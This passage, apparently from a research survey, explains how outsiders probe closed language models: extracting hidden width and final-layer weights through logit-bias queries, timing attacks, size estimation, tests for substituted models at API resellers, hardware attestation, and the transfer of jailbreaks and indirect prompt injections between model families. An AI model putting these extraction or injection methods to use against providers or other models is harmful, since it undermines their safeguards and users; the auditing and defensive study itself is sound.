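The result, $z$, contains one logit per token in the vocabulary. A model might have a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens but a width of only 4,096, so 4,096 numbers determine all 100,000 logits.

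Here is a toy model with five tokens and a width of two:

| Token | Row of $W$ | Prompt 1, $h=(1,2)$ | Prompt 2, $h=(3,1)$ | Prompt 3, $h=(2,-1)$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | (1, 0) | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| B | (0, 1) | 2 | 1 | −1 |
| C | (1, 1) | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| D | (1, −1) | −1 | 2 | 3 |
| E | (2, 1) | 4 | 7 | 3 |

An outsider sees the logits but not $W$ or $h$. The logits for prompt 3 equal those for prompt 2 minus those for prompt 1. Any further prompt would also give a combination of the first two columns, because every hidden vector has only two numbers. So although each prompt has five logits, the logit vectors all lie on one plane.

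Real combinations are too complicated to spot by eye, so outsiders use singular value decomposition. The number of non-zero singular values equals the number of independent directions in the data. For the three columns of logits here, the singular values are 10.9, 3.9 and 0, so the width is two. The method needs more than $d$ prompts because two prompts would also have given two non-zero values, and the outsider could not have known whether a third would add another.

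It also works with log probabilities, because subtracting each column's average removes the constant that separates them from the logits.

Computers round numbers, so the last singular values are tiny instead of zero, and the outsider looks for a sharp drop in the values. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) tested this on six open models. The estimated width was within one of the true width for five of them. For GPT-2 Small it was 757 instead of 768, because that model effectively uses only 757 of its dimensions.

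### The two attacks of March 2024

Commercial services didn't return all the logits. OpenAI's API gave log probabilities for only the five most likely tokens, but it let users add a bias to any token's logit. A large enough bias pushes a token into the top five. If a bias of 10 puts a token's logit 3 above that of a reference token, it must have been 7 below without the bias. Each query can compare four tokens with the reference.

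Finding the width takes slightly more than $d$ tokens and $d$ prompts, not the whole vocabulary. For a width of 4,096, this is about 4.2 million queries at four tokens each. The queries can be very short, so the cost is modest. Carlini and colleagues found the widths of five OpenAI models, with the company's permission:

| Model | Width | Cost of finding it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ada | 1,024 | $1 |
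| babbage | 2,048 | $2 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | $200 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | $800 |

OpenAI confirmed that all five were exactly right and asked the researchers not to publish the last two. The researchers also recovered the whole final matrix of ada for $4 and of babbage for $12, except for an unknown mixing of the hidden dimensions. They saw no obvious way to extend the attack to earlier layers.

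Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, independently discovered the same weakness. They collected nearly 6,000 outputs from gpt-3.5-turbo for under $1,000 and found that the singular values dropped between the 4,600th and the 4,650th. They guessed that the model's width was 4,096, since widths are traditionally powers of two and faulty outputs can only add dimensions. About 500 faulty outputs would explain the difference. Their guess is plausible, but babbage-002's width of 1,536 isn't a power of two, so it is safer to conclude only that gpt-3.5-turbo's width was at most 4,650.

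Both attacks are now history in their original form, because OpenAI and Google changed their APIs in response.

### From width to total size

A model's parameter count depends on both its width and its number of layers. A common rule of thumb for a standard transformer, the usual design for language models, is $12Ld^2$ parameters, where $L$ is the number of layers and $d$ is the width. With a width of 4,096, 32 layers give about 6.4 billion parameters and 64 layers give about 12.9 billion.

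Finlayson and colleagues suggested that gpt-3.5-turbo has about 7 billion parameters, because most known models with a width of 4,096 are about that size and unusually narrow or wide models often perform worse. This figure covers only the parameters active for each token. A mixture-of-experts model, such as GLM-5.3-Flash, has many groups of parameters, called experts, and sends each token to only a few of them, so its total size can be very large even if its width is modest.

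The width is better evidence of a change. If it differs between January and March, the provider has probably replaced the model, even if the name is the same.

### Output geometry as a signature

In the toy model, the plane depends only on $W$. A model with a different final matrix would almost certainly have a different plane, so the plane can serve as a signature. A system prompt changes the hidden vectors but not $W$, so it doesn't change the signature. Finlayson and colleagues tested an output from one training checkpoint (a saved copy) of Pythia-70m, a small open model. The output fitted that checkpoint's signature but not those of the checkpoints just before and after.

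The signature is therefore much more specific than a model family, and a match is strong evidence that two systems share a final matrix. If the logits for a prompt change but the signature stays the same, the provider has probably changed the hidden instructions or retrained only parts of the model outside the final matrix. A mismatch is weak evidence against one model being descended from the other, because even slight further training of the final matrix changes the signature.

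Anyone who has worked out a model's signature can also forge outputs that fit it. *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2025) describes a signature that is harder to fake. Nearly all modern models normalise the hidden vector just before the final matrix, which places it on the surface of a sphere. The matrix then stretches the sphere into a many-dimensional ellipse.

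Suppose the toy model scales its hidden vectors to a length of 1. The logits of tokens A and B are the two numbers in the hidden vector, so their squares must add up to 1. The logits (0.6, 0.8, 1.4, −0.2, 2.0) meet this condition. If all five are doubled, they stay on the model's plane but are no longer on its ellipse.

Finding the plane takes about $d$ outputs, while finding the ellipse takes about $d(d+3)/2$, or 8.4 million for a width of 4,096. At OpenAI's prices in September 2025, collecting enough outputs would have cost about $1,000 for babbage-002 and $150,000 for gpt-3.5-turbo. For a model with 70 billion parameters, priced like GPT-4 Turbo, it would have cost over $16 million. The calculation is an even bigger obstacle because its running time grows as $d^6$. Doubling the width multiplies the time by 64, and a rough extrapolation to a 70-billion-parameter model gives thousands of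 years.

The same difficulty keeps outsiders from using the ellipse to check a closed model, unless the provider shares the ellipse with them or a trusted third party. A forger could also rearrange genuine outputs into a text that the model never wrote.

Both signatures depend on log probabilities. Finlayson and colleagues reported that, as of October 2025, OpenAI was the only major commercial provider that gave access to them, and only for a handful of models and through workarounds. That may have changed in 2026, but a single request shows what a particular endpoint returns. Anyone can run an open model and read its logits directly.

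### What a cache gives away

Response times can reveal part of the architecture even when a service returns no probabilities. Many providers use prompt caching, which stores the work done on a recent prompt. If a new prompt starts with the same text, the system reuses that work and responds sooner.

Gu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, used this to study OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small, an embedding model used for purposes such as search. Some embedding models are decoders, in which the calculations for each token depend only on earlier tokens. If only the end of a prompt changes, the stored calculations for the beginning are still valid. Others are encoders, in which every token affects every other, so a change anywhere makes all the stored calculations useless.

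The test for prompts with the same beginning worked like this:

1. Send a prompt of 5,000 random letters up to 25 times, so that the system stores it.
2. Send a prompt with the same first 95% and a different ending, and time the response.
3. Time the response to a completely new random prompt.
4. Collect 250 timings of each kind, and test whether the difference is larger than chance would explain.

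Prompts that began the same way as earlier ones got faster responses, so the model must be decoder-only, assuming it is a transformer. OpenAI had not published that detail. Gu and colleagues also checked that changing a prompt's ending changed the embedding, so the system was not just returning a stored answer.

Network delays and server load make single timings unreliable, so the test needs many of them. Routing also complicates the test, because each server may have its own cache. This could explain why the embedding model needed 25 repeats when one was enough for most of the other services with caching.

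The lack of a measurable difference in response times is only weak evidence that an API doesn't use a cache. Gu and colleagues found no significant difference for DeepSeek's API, even though the token counts it returned showed that it was using one.

### The rhythm of tokens

Chat services usually send an answer in pieces as the model writes it. Encryption hides the words, but someone watching the connection can still see when each packet arrives and how big it is. *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks* (2026) used these patterns to recognise ten open models. It gave every model the same prompts and compared the number, size, duration and spacing of the traffic bursts.

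These patterns also depend on the serving software and on how data is packed for transmission. According to the paper, its traffic comparison can't separate these effects from the time a model takes to generate a token. An observer may therefore be recognising a model on a particular server, and the same model could have different timing at another provider.

The timing of tokens also depends on the prompt. *Remote Timing Attacks on Efficient Language Model Inference* (2024) timed packets from OpenAI's models and identified, with 94.7% accuracy, which of two known prompts a user had sent. Some packets contained more than one token, so the gaps between packets did not always match the gaps between tokens. Comparisons of models by timing should therefore use the same prompt, and some of the difference will probably come from the service rather than the models.

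### Size from speed and price

Larger models need more computing per token, so they tend to be slower and more expensive. Suppose a server can read 8 trillion bytes of memory per second and produces 100 tokens per second for a single user. It can read at most 80 billion bytes per token, so if each parameter takes up one byte, the model has at most 80 billion active parameters.

An outsider has to guess most of these numbers. If the provider has compressed each parameter to half a byte, the limit doubles to 160 billion. It doubles again if the system produces two tokens each time it reads the parameters, as some speed-up methods allow. Batching, in which a server handles several users' requests together, can slow each answer and make the model look larger than it is. Prices also include the provider's profit or loss. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, puts the uncertainty of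 estimates from speed and price at a factor of two or more.

### Size from memory

Li instead estimates a model's size from how many obscure facts it can recall. A model can often work out the answer to a reasoning problem, but it has to store a fact such as the year a little-known museum opened, and each parameter can store only a few bits of information.

Li wrote 1,400 questions, kept 1,311 after removing ambiguous ones, and tested 93 open models ranging from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters. Each tenfold increase in size added about 15.9 percentage points to the score. When Li left out each model in turn and estimated its size from the others, the typical error was a factor of 1.48, and 72% of estimates were within a factor of two. The 90% range extends a factor of 3.2 in either direction. Estimates above a trillion parameters are even less reliable because few open models are that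 large.

In mixture-of-experts models, the scores followed the total number of parameters more closely than the number active for each token. Speed depends more on the active parameters, so a model with broad knowledge but very fast responses probably uses a mixture of experts.

Refusals can make this method seriously underestimate a model's size. At 15.9 points per tenfold increase in size, a model that loses five points by declining questions it could get right will look about half its size. Li's estimates for Claude Opus 4.5, 4.6, 4.7 and 4.8 without reasoning are about 892 billion, 1.3 trillion, 538 billion and 236 billion parameters. Li attributes the decline to more frequent refusals rather than smaller models.

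Two outside reviewers, Sturb and LawrenceC, found that an earlier version of the paper did not score answers as it described, and that its largest estimates depended heavily on the penalty for wrong answers. Li removed the penalty in response.

*Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization* (Nikolić, 2026) estimates a model's size using famous texts instead of obscure facts. The method gives the model fragments of 37 works, such as *Alice in Wonderland* and the US Constitution, and checks how often it correctly predicts the next word. Nikolić tested the method on 19 models that use all their parameters for every token, leaving each model out of the calibration when estimating its size. Every estimate was within a factor of two of the true size.

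The size of mixture-of-experts models is harder to estimate, so Nikolić gives only a lower bound. The bounds held for all 16 models tested, but they ranged from 11% to 86% of the true size. The method halves the raw estimate to get the bound. Without halving, the bound would have failed for WizardLM-2, which has 176 billion parameters but a raw estimate of 302 billion.

The two studies cover some of the same closed models (all figures are in billions of parameters):

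| Model | Nikolić: raw estimate | Nikolić: lower bound | Li: estimate | Li: 90% range |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 866 | 433 | 1,600 | 503 to 5,100 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 563 | 405 | 766 | 240 to 2,500 |
| GPT-5.4 | 163 | 111 | 1,100 | 334 to 3,400 |
| GPT-4.1 | 122 | 111 | 2,200 | 677 to 6,900 |

Li's estimates are all above Nikolić's lower bounds, so the studies don't strictly contradict each other. But they rank the models differently. Nikolić's raw estimates put Claude Sonnet 4.6 at more than four times the size of GPT-4.1, while Li's put GPT-4.1 at nearly three times the size of Claude Sonnet 4.6.

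Differences in training may explain part of the disagreement. Claude models often refuse obscure questions, which lowers Li's estimates for them. Nikolić warns that a model trained not to recite well-known texts would seem smaller than it is, although there is no direct evidence that this happened to GPT-4.1. These estimates are too uncertain to show which of two developers has the larger model.

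## How can a customer check that the named model is the one answering?

Customers don't have to estimate a model's size or pick it out of a long list, because the provider has already told them its name. They only need to know whether the answers fit that name. If something seems wrong, there are four common explanations:

| What changed | How it happens | Where to look first |
| --- | --- | --- |
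| Another model | The provider sells a different model under the advertised name | Token counts and identification probes |
| Lower precision | The provider stores the same weights with fewer bits | Many answers, compared with those of a full-precision copy |
| Added instructions | The provider puts its own text before the customer's message | Billed input tokens |
| Silent update | The model changes but the name stays the same | The customer's own older answers |

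Of these, only selling another model clearly fails to give the customer what they paid for. Providers lower the precision to save memory. A model with 70 billion parameters takes up 140 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter, but only 35 at 4 bits, so it fits on fewer chips. The answers often change little, but lower precision can bring back refusals, as it did in Perplexity's compressed version of DeepSeek-R1.

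### Comparing two sets of answers

To test an endpoint, a customer needs a trusted copy of the model. Anyone can download and run an open model. For a closed model, the nearest substitute is the developer's own API, so customers can check a reseller this way but not the developer.

The customer has to collect many answers from each source and check whether both sets could have come from the same distribution, because two copies of the same model can answer the same question differently. Parikh cites an experiment in which Qwen3 235B gave 80 distinct completions in 1,000 tries, even at temperature zero. The number of requests a server handles together affects how it rounds its calculations, and a tiny difference in rounding can change a word.

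Gao, Liang and Guestrin do this in *Model Equality Testing* (2025) with a statistic called the maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD. It requires a kernel, $k$, which is a function that measures how similar two answers are. If $x$ and $x'$ are answers from the trusted copy, and $y$ and $y'$ are answers from the endpoint, then

$$\text{MMD}^2=E[k(x,x')]+E[k(y,y')]-2E[k(x,y)]$$

where $E$ is the average over many pairs. The formula compares how similar answers are within each source with how similar they are across the two.

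Suppose the prompt asks for a smell, and $k$ is 1 if two answers are identical and 0 if they aren't. The trusted copy answers "lavender" 80% of the time and "petrichor" 20% of the time, while the endpoint gives those answers 60% and 40% of the time. Two answers from the trusted copy match with probability 0.68, two from the endpoint with probability 0.52, and one from each with probability 0.56. The squared discrepancy is 0.68 + 0.52 − 2 × 0.56, or 0.08. It would be zero if the distributions were the same. For longer answers, a kernel can measure partial matches, for instance by counting the positions at which two texts have the same character.

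With real samples, the estimated discrepancy is rarely exactly zero. To find out how large it could be by chance, the customer mixes the two sets of answers, splits them at random and recalculates the discrepancy, perhaps 1,000 times. If the original estimate is larger than 95% of the shuffled ones, the sources probably differ.

Smaller differences take more answers to detect. For an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the share of "lavender" answers from 80% to 60%, a customer needs about 78 answers from each source. For a fall from 80% to 78%, they need about 6,500 from each. Using many prompts helps because small differences add up across them, but a lower-precision version of the same model is still usually much harder to detect than a different model.

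Zhu, Ye and colleagues' rank-based uniformity test (2025) needs only one answer from the endpoint for each prompt. The customer generates, say, 99 answers to the same prompt with the trusted copy, scores all 100 by how likely the trusted copy was to write them, and notes where the endpoint's answer ranks. If the endpoint runs the same model, every rank from 1 to 100 is equally likely. Over 100 prompts, about ten of the endpoint's answers should then fall in the lowest tenth, and finding 30 there would be very strong evidence of a difference. Since the endpoint never receives the same prompt twice, the provider is less likely to notice the test. But the customer must be able to score answers with the trusted copy, which is easy only if the weights are open.

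### When honest models fail

Gao, Liang and Guestrin found that 11 of 31 endpoints for Llama models had a different distribution of answers from Meta's original weights. The test detects any change in the distribution, and lower precision or an added instruction can cause one, so the result doesn't mean that the 11 endpoints were serving another model.

*AgentProv* (2026) measured how often tests wrongly reject the genuine model when a provider has injected a prompt. By Parikh's account, Gao, Liang and Guestrin's test did so 67% of the time, and the rank-based test 53%. The tests did detect a real change in the answers, but that change doesn't prove that the weights are different. The surplus tokens on many bills suggest that injected prompts are common enough for these errors to matter.

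Parikh's audit shows that an endpoint can differ from other providers' endpoints for the same model and still most closely match that model. In addition to using the one-word identification method, Parikh compared each of 96 endpoints with other providers' versions. This comparison flagged 22 as different, but 18 of those were still closest to the advertised model out of 94 candidates. The reasoning setting accounted for some of the differences. Of the 15 endpoints for DeepSeek V4 Flash, 11 reasoned on nearly every call, three never did, and one did so on 38% of calls.

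An equality test is a good way to detect a change, but identification is a better way to find out whether the model caused it. Billed token counts can then help distinguish added instructions from other causes.

The same tools can detect a silent update if the customer has saved older answers. Models that stay the same seem to give fairly stable answers. Parikh put 31 questions to 14 models again, weeks to three months after the original runs, and their most common answers matched on 89% of questions. When one day's answers were split in half, the two halves matched on 84%, although each half had fewer samples. A customer who reruns a test every week with a 5% false alarm rate should expect two or three false alarms a year even if nothing changes, so it makes sense to use a stricter threshold or repeat the test before complaining.

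### One impostor among 96 endpoints

OpenRouter sends requests for an open model to one of several providers, whose prices for the same model can differ up to thirtyfold. Parikh directed requests to each provider in turn, asked all 96 questions four times, and spent $7.20 in total. Four endpoints were closer to another model than to the one they advertised:

| Advertised model | Closest match | Rank of advertised model among 94 | Likely explanation |
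| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Gemma 4 31B | 91 | Another model |
| Kimi K2.5 | Kimi K2 | 2 | Reasoning switched off |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | Mistral Small 2603 | 5 | Unresolved |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | Qwen 3.8 27B | 4 | Unresolved |

There is very strong evidence that the Llama 4 Maverick endpoint was serving a different model. Its answers to a question were on average about 1,100 times as likely under Gemma's profile as under Maverick's. It identified itself as Gemma 4 in two of three tries, while two other Maverick endpoints always identified themselves as Llama. OpenRouter billed 20, 43 and 24 input tokens for three test messages sent to the endpoint, which exactly matches the counts for Gemma 4. The counts for the other Maverick endpoints were 15, 40 and 21. A fixed hidden instruction can't explain these differences of 5, 3 and 3 tokens, because it would add the same number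 of tokens to every message.

When Parikh reported this on October 14, 2026, the provider replied that the endpoint served Meta's official release of Llama 4 Maverick at 8-bit precision. The provider didn't address the token counts. OpenRouter reproduced the counts the next day and had stopped listing the endpoint by October 20.

The problem appeared at only one endpoint in 96, but it may have affected many Maverick customers. On the day of the audit, Parikh also sent ten requests for Maverick without choosing a provider, and four came back with Gemma's token counts.

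The mismatched Mistral endpoint belonged to Mistral itself, so many customers would have used it as their trusted copy. Mistral may have been serving a newer release under the old name, or a hidden prefix of 12 tokens may have changed the genuine model's answers. The two releases share a tokenizer, so the token counts could not distinguish between these explanations.

The DeepSeek V4 Flash endpoint narrowly failed to match the named model, and its closest match changed to Grok 4.5 in later runs. Its token counts fitted DeepSeek's tokenizer plus a hidden prefix. But it reasoned at far greater length than the other DeepSeek endpoint in that test, and in its reasoning it listed an instruction that it was "trained by Google". Models often invent such instructions, so this one is weak evidence of a substitution.

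Parikh's reference profiles had a weakness similar to that of Mistral's API, because Parikh had collected them through OpenRouter without choosing providers. About 17% of the answers in the Mistral Small 3.2 profile probably came from the endpoint that later failed. Parikh therefore rebuilt the profiles from other providers' matching endpoints. The four mismatches remained, and 90 of the 91 endpoints that could be rechecked still matched.

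### Unofficial resellers

*Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found failures to be much more common among "shadow APIs", unofficial services that resell cheap access to models such as GPT-5 without regional restrictions. 山下 (2026), in *ちまたの“格安GPT”、中身は偽物？*, reports that the researchers found 17 such services, which 187 academic papers had used. Fifteen of the services were run by individuals whose identity could not be verified.

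Of 24 endpoints tested, 11 failed a fingerprint check. Some endpoints sold as GPT-5 or GPT-4o mini matched small open models such as GLM-4-9B and Qwen2.5-7B. Requests for DeepSeek-Reasoner, which reasons before answering, sometimes got answers that looked like they came from DeepSeek-Chat, which answers without reasoning first.

A service can pass the fingerprint check and still give poor answers. Gemini 2.5 Flash matched its fingerprint but scored only about 37% on a set of medical questions at all three resellers tested, compared with 83.82% through Google's API. The check may have missed a substitution, or the resellers may have used the right model with settings that made its answers worse. A customer who cares about medical questions should include some in the test.

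### Why the failure rates differ

The audits found failure rates of 4% (Parikh), 35% (Gao, Liang and Guestrin) and 46% (Zhang and colleagues). Chance doesn't explain the gap between the lowest and highest rates. The 95% intervals are roughly 2% to 10% for Parikh's 96 endpoints and 28% to 65% for the 24 reseller endpoints that Zhang and colleagues tested. The second interval may be too narrow, because the 24 endpoints were probably eight models at each of three resellers, and one dishonest reseller could have caused several of the failures.

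The sellers had different incentives. Providers on OpenRouter can download an open model for free, so substituting another model saves them money only if it is cheaper to run. A reseller of GPT-5 has to get each genuine answer from OpenAI. If it charges less than OpenAI, it has to cut costs somewhere, and substituting a small open model is an easy way to do that. A low price doesn't prove that the model is fake, though, since some resellers get genuine access with stolen cards or API keys.

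The definitions of failure also differ. Gao, Liang and Guestrin counted any detectable difference from Meta's weights, while Parikh counted only endpoints that were closer to another model. Of Parikh's 96 endpoints, 22 (23%) would have failed if a difference from other providers were enough, but only one would have failed if a confirmed substitution were required. Customers should check what counts as a failure in a published rate before using it to choose a provider.

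### Kimi customers who got answers from Claude

A provider can also substitute a better model. On September 10, 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* alleged that Moonshot had silently forwarded Kimi customers' requests to Claude and shown the customers Claude's answers. Anthropic said that Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 requests in one ten-day period through 5,380 fraudulent accounts, most of which appeared to be in Singapore and Japan. That averages fewer than six requests per account per day, few enough for each account to pass for an ordinary user. Anthropic also said that Moonshot saved some of the exchanges to train its own models.

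The evidence came from Anthropic, which could see the requests, their content and the accounts that sent them. It says it uses metadata and signs of irregular activity to link such accounts to an organisation. In one example, an engineer who thought they were using Kimi revealed working login credentials from several Chinese companies. Anthropic gives counts and examples like this one but not the underlying logs, so outsiders can't check how it traced the accounts to Moonshot. Anthropic also competes with Moonshot, although it could see the traffic much better than any Kimi customer could.

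Anthropic made a similar allegation against DeepSeek. It said DeepSeek looked for text in incoming requests showing that the customer was using an outside coding tool, such as Claude Code or OpenCode, and relayed requests from selected customers to Claude Opus.

Moonshot declined to comment to Bloomberg, and DeepSeek did not answer an enquiry sent outside office hours, according to *Kimi被指找Claude代答，中國AI自主能力受質疑* (林, 2026). Neither company had commented publicly by September 22, when *China is investigating the AI labs Anthropic named* (Stan, 2026) relayed The Information's report that China's internet regulator had questioned staff at both. The regulator had not decided on any penalty. Companies often stay silent during an investigation, and their silence is weak evidence of whether the allegations are true.

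Customers would have had trouble detecting this kind of relay. Anthropic did not say what share of Kimi's traffic was relayed, but if it was 2%, a customer who sent 100 probes would have received about two answers from Claude, too few to change the averages much. Token counts might not have helped either, since a provider can report false ones. If DeepSeek chose its targets as Anthropic describes, plain probes through the API would have reached the genuine model every time. It is therefore best to test through the same tool and account as everyday work, and to look for both changes in the average and individual answers that don't fit.

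A provider that knows the test questions can cheat more directly. Parikh points out that it could send those questions to the genuine model, put the expected answers in a hidden prompt, or train a cheaper model to imitate them. Keeping some questions secret and changing them regularly should help, but Parikh has not tested this.

### A signed statement from the hardware

Hardware attestation avoids the need to infer the model from its answers. The customer instead receives a signed statement of which program and weights a machine has loaded. Cai and colleagues (2025), whom Parikh cites, argue that checks based on software alone are unreliable and propose running models on hardware that can provide this. In outline, it works as follows:

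1. The chip's manufacturer puts a secret signing key in the chip and publishes a certificate with which anyone can check its signatures.
2. The server loads the model into protected memory, which even the server's owner should not be able to read or change. It then calculates a hash of the program and the weights, a short code that is different if even one bit is different.
3. The customer's software sends a random number, so that the provider can't reuse an old statement.
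4. The chip signs the hash, the random number and the encryption key for the connection.
5. The customer's software checks the signature and compares the hash with the expected one.

Lower precision changes the weights and their hash, so one statement can reveal a change that might otherwise take thousands of answers to detect. A relay like the one Anthropic described would also be hard to hide, because the customer's encrypted connection ends inside the protected memory, and a program that forwards requests elsewhere has a different hash from one that doesn't. This assumes that someone the customer trusts has inspected the approved program. Hidden instructions show up only if the hash covers them too.

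Anyone can calculate the expected hash of an open model's weights. For a closed model, outsiders have to trust the developer about what the hash represents, but they could still detect a silent update by checking whether the hash has changed.

Attestation needs suitable chips and the provider's cooperation. It also slows responses somewhat, because the system has to encrypt data moving between the main processor and the graphics chips that run the model. Nvidia's data-centre chips have supported attestation since the H100 generation. Apple uses it in Private Cloud Compute, the servers that handle some AI requests from iPhones. The phones send data only to servers whose software appears in a public log. Attestation still seems uncommon among commercial language model APIs.

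The protection is weaker against someone who has physical access to the machine, as a provider often does. In 2025, an attack called TEE.fail extracted signing keys from Intel server processors using equipment attached to the memory. A dishonest provider could use such a key to sign a false statement about which model it was running.

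## Which strengths and weaknesses does probing expose, and who uses them?

A customer who has confirmed a model's name still doesn't know what the system does well or badly. Benchmarks help, but they cover only what their designers thought to test. Some researchers therefore have one language model write the test questions for another.

### One model examines another

Lu, Hu and Clune (2025), in *Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration*, call the model that writes the questions the scientist and the model that answers them the subject. One model can play both roles. The search runs in a loop:

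1. The scientist looks at a random selection of the tasks found so far and proposes a new kind of task, written as code with instructions and a way to score answers.
2. It compares the proposal with the most similar earlier tasks and drops it if it adds nothing new.
3. The subject attempts the task several times.
4. The system records a capability if the subject consistently succeeds, and a failure if it consistently fails.

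A clustering program then groups similar tasks, and the scientist writes a report on each group.

With GPT-4o in both roles, 5,000 rounds produced 1,330 tasks in 25 groups, at a cost of about ten cents per task. GPT-4o solved a logic riddle with 17 clues. But when asked to reverse the words of a sentence, capitalise them and replace "dog" with "cat", it left out the last step.

Human reviewers judged 92.2% of the tasks clear and valid. They mostly agreed with the automatic scores, though these were slightly too high and less reliable on very difficult tasks. A reported success on a hard task is therefore worth checking.

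The results also depend on which model acts as the scientist. Claude Sonnet 3.5 found 2,873 tasks for the same subject, many of them stranger, such as inventing a language for a species that navigates by echo. With GPT-4o as the scientist, about 20% of proposals were still new after 5,000 rounds, so the search was far from complete.

Saban (2026), in *FailureScope*, groups tasks by which models fail them, so a group can include tasks on different subjects. Using 2,664 tasks and 18 models, Saban predicted one model's failures from the others' results with an AUC of 0.88. In 88% of comparisons between a task the model failed and one it passed, the failed task had the higher predicted risk. The groups also help an outsider who pays per query choose a small but informative set of tasks.

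However, automatic grading can be badly wrong. When Saban examined attacks on AI agents, the success rates given by a language-model judge differed by 73 to 100 percentage points from those based on what the agents actually did.

*ProbeLLM* (2026) describes an automated search for recurring types of failure and warns that attackers could use it to find exploitable behaviour more efficiently.

### Ceiling and floor

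A system that can do a task may not do it every time. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured this inconsistency with 544 easy questions, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture are not steaming. The questions form 136 sets of four close variants, and each of 18 models answered every question six times.

The ceiling is the chance of at least one correct answer when drawing four of the six answers to each question in a set. The floor is the chance that all 16 are correct. If a model answered question $j$ correctly $c_j$ times out of six, the floor for the set is

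$$\prod_{j=1}^{4}\frac{\binom{c_j}{4}}{\binom{6}{4}}$$

Suppose a model answers three of the four questions correctly on all six tries and misses the fourth once. Its accuracy is 23/24, or 96%, but its floor for that set is 5/15, or 33%.

The best five models got 96% to 98% of single tries right and had a ceiling of 100%, but their floor averaged 85.8%. The gap was much larger for weaker models:

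| Model | Single try | Ceiling | Floor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 100% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 100% | 85.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 100% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 99.3% | 63.0% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 74.8% | 98.5% | 25.6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 98.8% | 18.6% |

If errors fell at random, a model with 97% accuracy would get 16 answers in a row right only 61% of the time. The best models did better than that because their errors were concentrated in a few questions. Across all the models, about half of the shortfall in the floor came from questions that a model got wrong all six times, and half from occasional slips. An outsider can find a consistent error with a single query, but needs repeated queries to find an occasional one.

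Kelly and colleagues conclude that leading models rarely lack the ability to do these tasks. That seems too generous, because one correct answer in 16 is enough to count toward the ceiling, and a model that fails a question six times out of six may well be unable to answer it.

Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers across the 18 models. The most common were misjudging a position, direction or path (31%) and miscounting objects (23%). More reasoning helped little with these. Raising Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from low to high lifted its floor from 55.1% to 97.5% on mathematical and algorithmic tasks, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% on vision. People, by contrast, did best on vision and worst on mathematical and algorithmic tasks, so an auditor's own sense of what is easy is a poor guide to where a model will fail.

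The authors kept only questions that at least one model in a test panel got wrong, so these figures don't measure error rates in everyday use. Some failures came from the layers around the model. Without refusals, Claude Opus 5.5's floor would have been 67.4% instead of 63.0%.

Models from different developers share many visual weaknesses. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) tested 24 models on 522 visual tasks. When at least five models failed a task, typically 80% of them failed for the same reason. An outsider can expect such weaknesses without knowing the model family.

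### Weaknesses that relatives share

Models in the same family do share other weaknesses. An attacker who has identified the family can look up what others have published about its members. The attacker can also practise on an open model from the same family, whereas the researchers who attacked Proofpoint's filter first had to build a copy.

In *One Leak Away*, Tan, Wen and colleagues (2025) tested jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to ignore its safety training. Jailbreaks prepared on an open model worked significantly better on retrained versions of that model than those prepared on unrelated models.

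The effect weakens with distance. *Black-Box Adversarial Patch Attacks on VLAs via Ancestor VLM Exploitation* (2026) shows this for OpenVLA, a model that controls robots. The researchers prepared disruptive visual patterns on three other models and measured how often the robot still completed its task, so a lower figure means a stronger attack:

| Pattern prepared on | Relation to OpenVLA | Robot's success rate |
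| --- | --- | --- |
| Prismatic-7B | Direct ancestor | 33% to 41% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | Same language model, different vision component | 44% to 45% |
| PaliGemma-3B | Neither component in common | Close to the rate with a random pattern |

Someone who knew only the family of OpenVLA's language model might therefore overestimate how well an attack would carry over.

Further training also weakens inherited attacks. *SW-ProxyCE* (2026) attacked brain-signal classifiers built on public models. At the same attack strength, average accuracy was about 26% when developers had added only a new final layer and 49% when they had retrained the whole model. The attack still did some damage to the retrained classifiers.

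*Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability* (Angell, Brinkmann and He, 2025) compared 20 open models using 10,329 hostile inputs. It measured similarity by how often two models represented the same ordinary prompts as close to each other. Attacks transferred well between all the very similar models, but also between some dissimilar ones, so a model with no close relatives can still be vulnerable.

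Whether an attack on one commercial model also works on another can depend more on how robust the first model is than on its family. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, ran a competition in which 464 people tried to manipulate 13 models by hiding instructions in material such as emails and web pages. The organisers then tried 2,679 of the successful attacks on every model. Attacks that had succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5, the most robust model, worked on the others 44% to 81% of the time. Those that had succeeded against Qwen3 VL 235B never worked on Claude Opus 4.5, although they worked 25% to 64% of the time on more vulnerable models. Only 44 of the attacks came from Claude Opus 4.5, so the figures for that group are less certain.

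Findings about one model's weaknesses may also not hold for later models in the same family. *Pattern Enhanced Multi-Turn Jailbreaking* (2025) found that GPT models had very similar weaknesses, with correlations of around 0.9, but that Llama 3 8B was more vulnerable than its Llama 2 predecessors. *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (2026) tested model-written code for security flaws and found that OpenAI's newest models produced a type of memory error that GPT-4o had not produced in the same tests. An outsider can use published results to decide what to test first, but still has to test the current version.

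### Tracing scam chatbots

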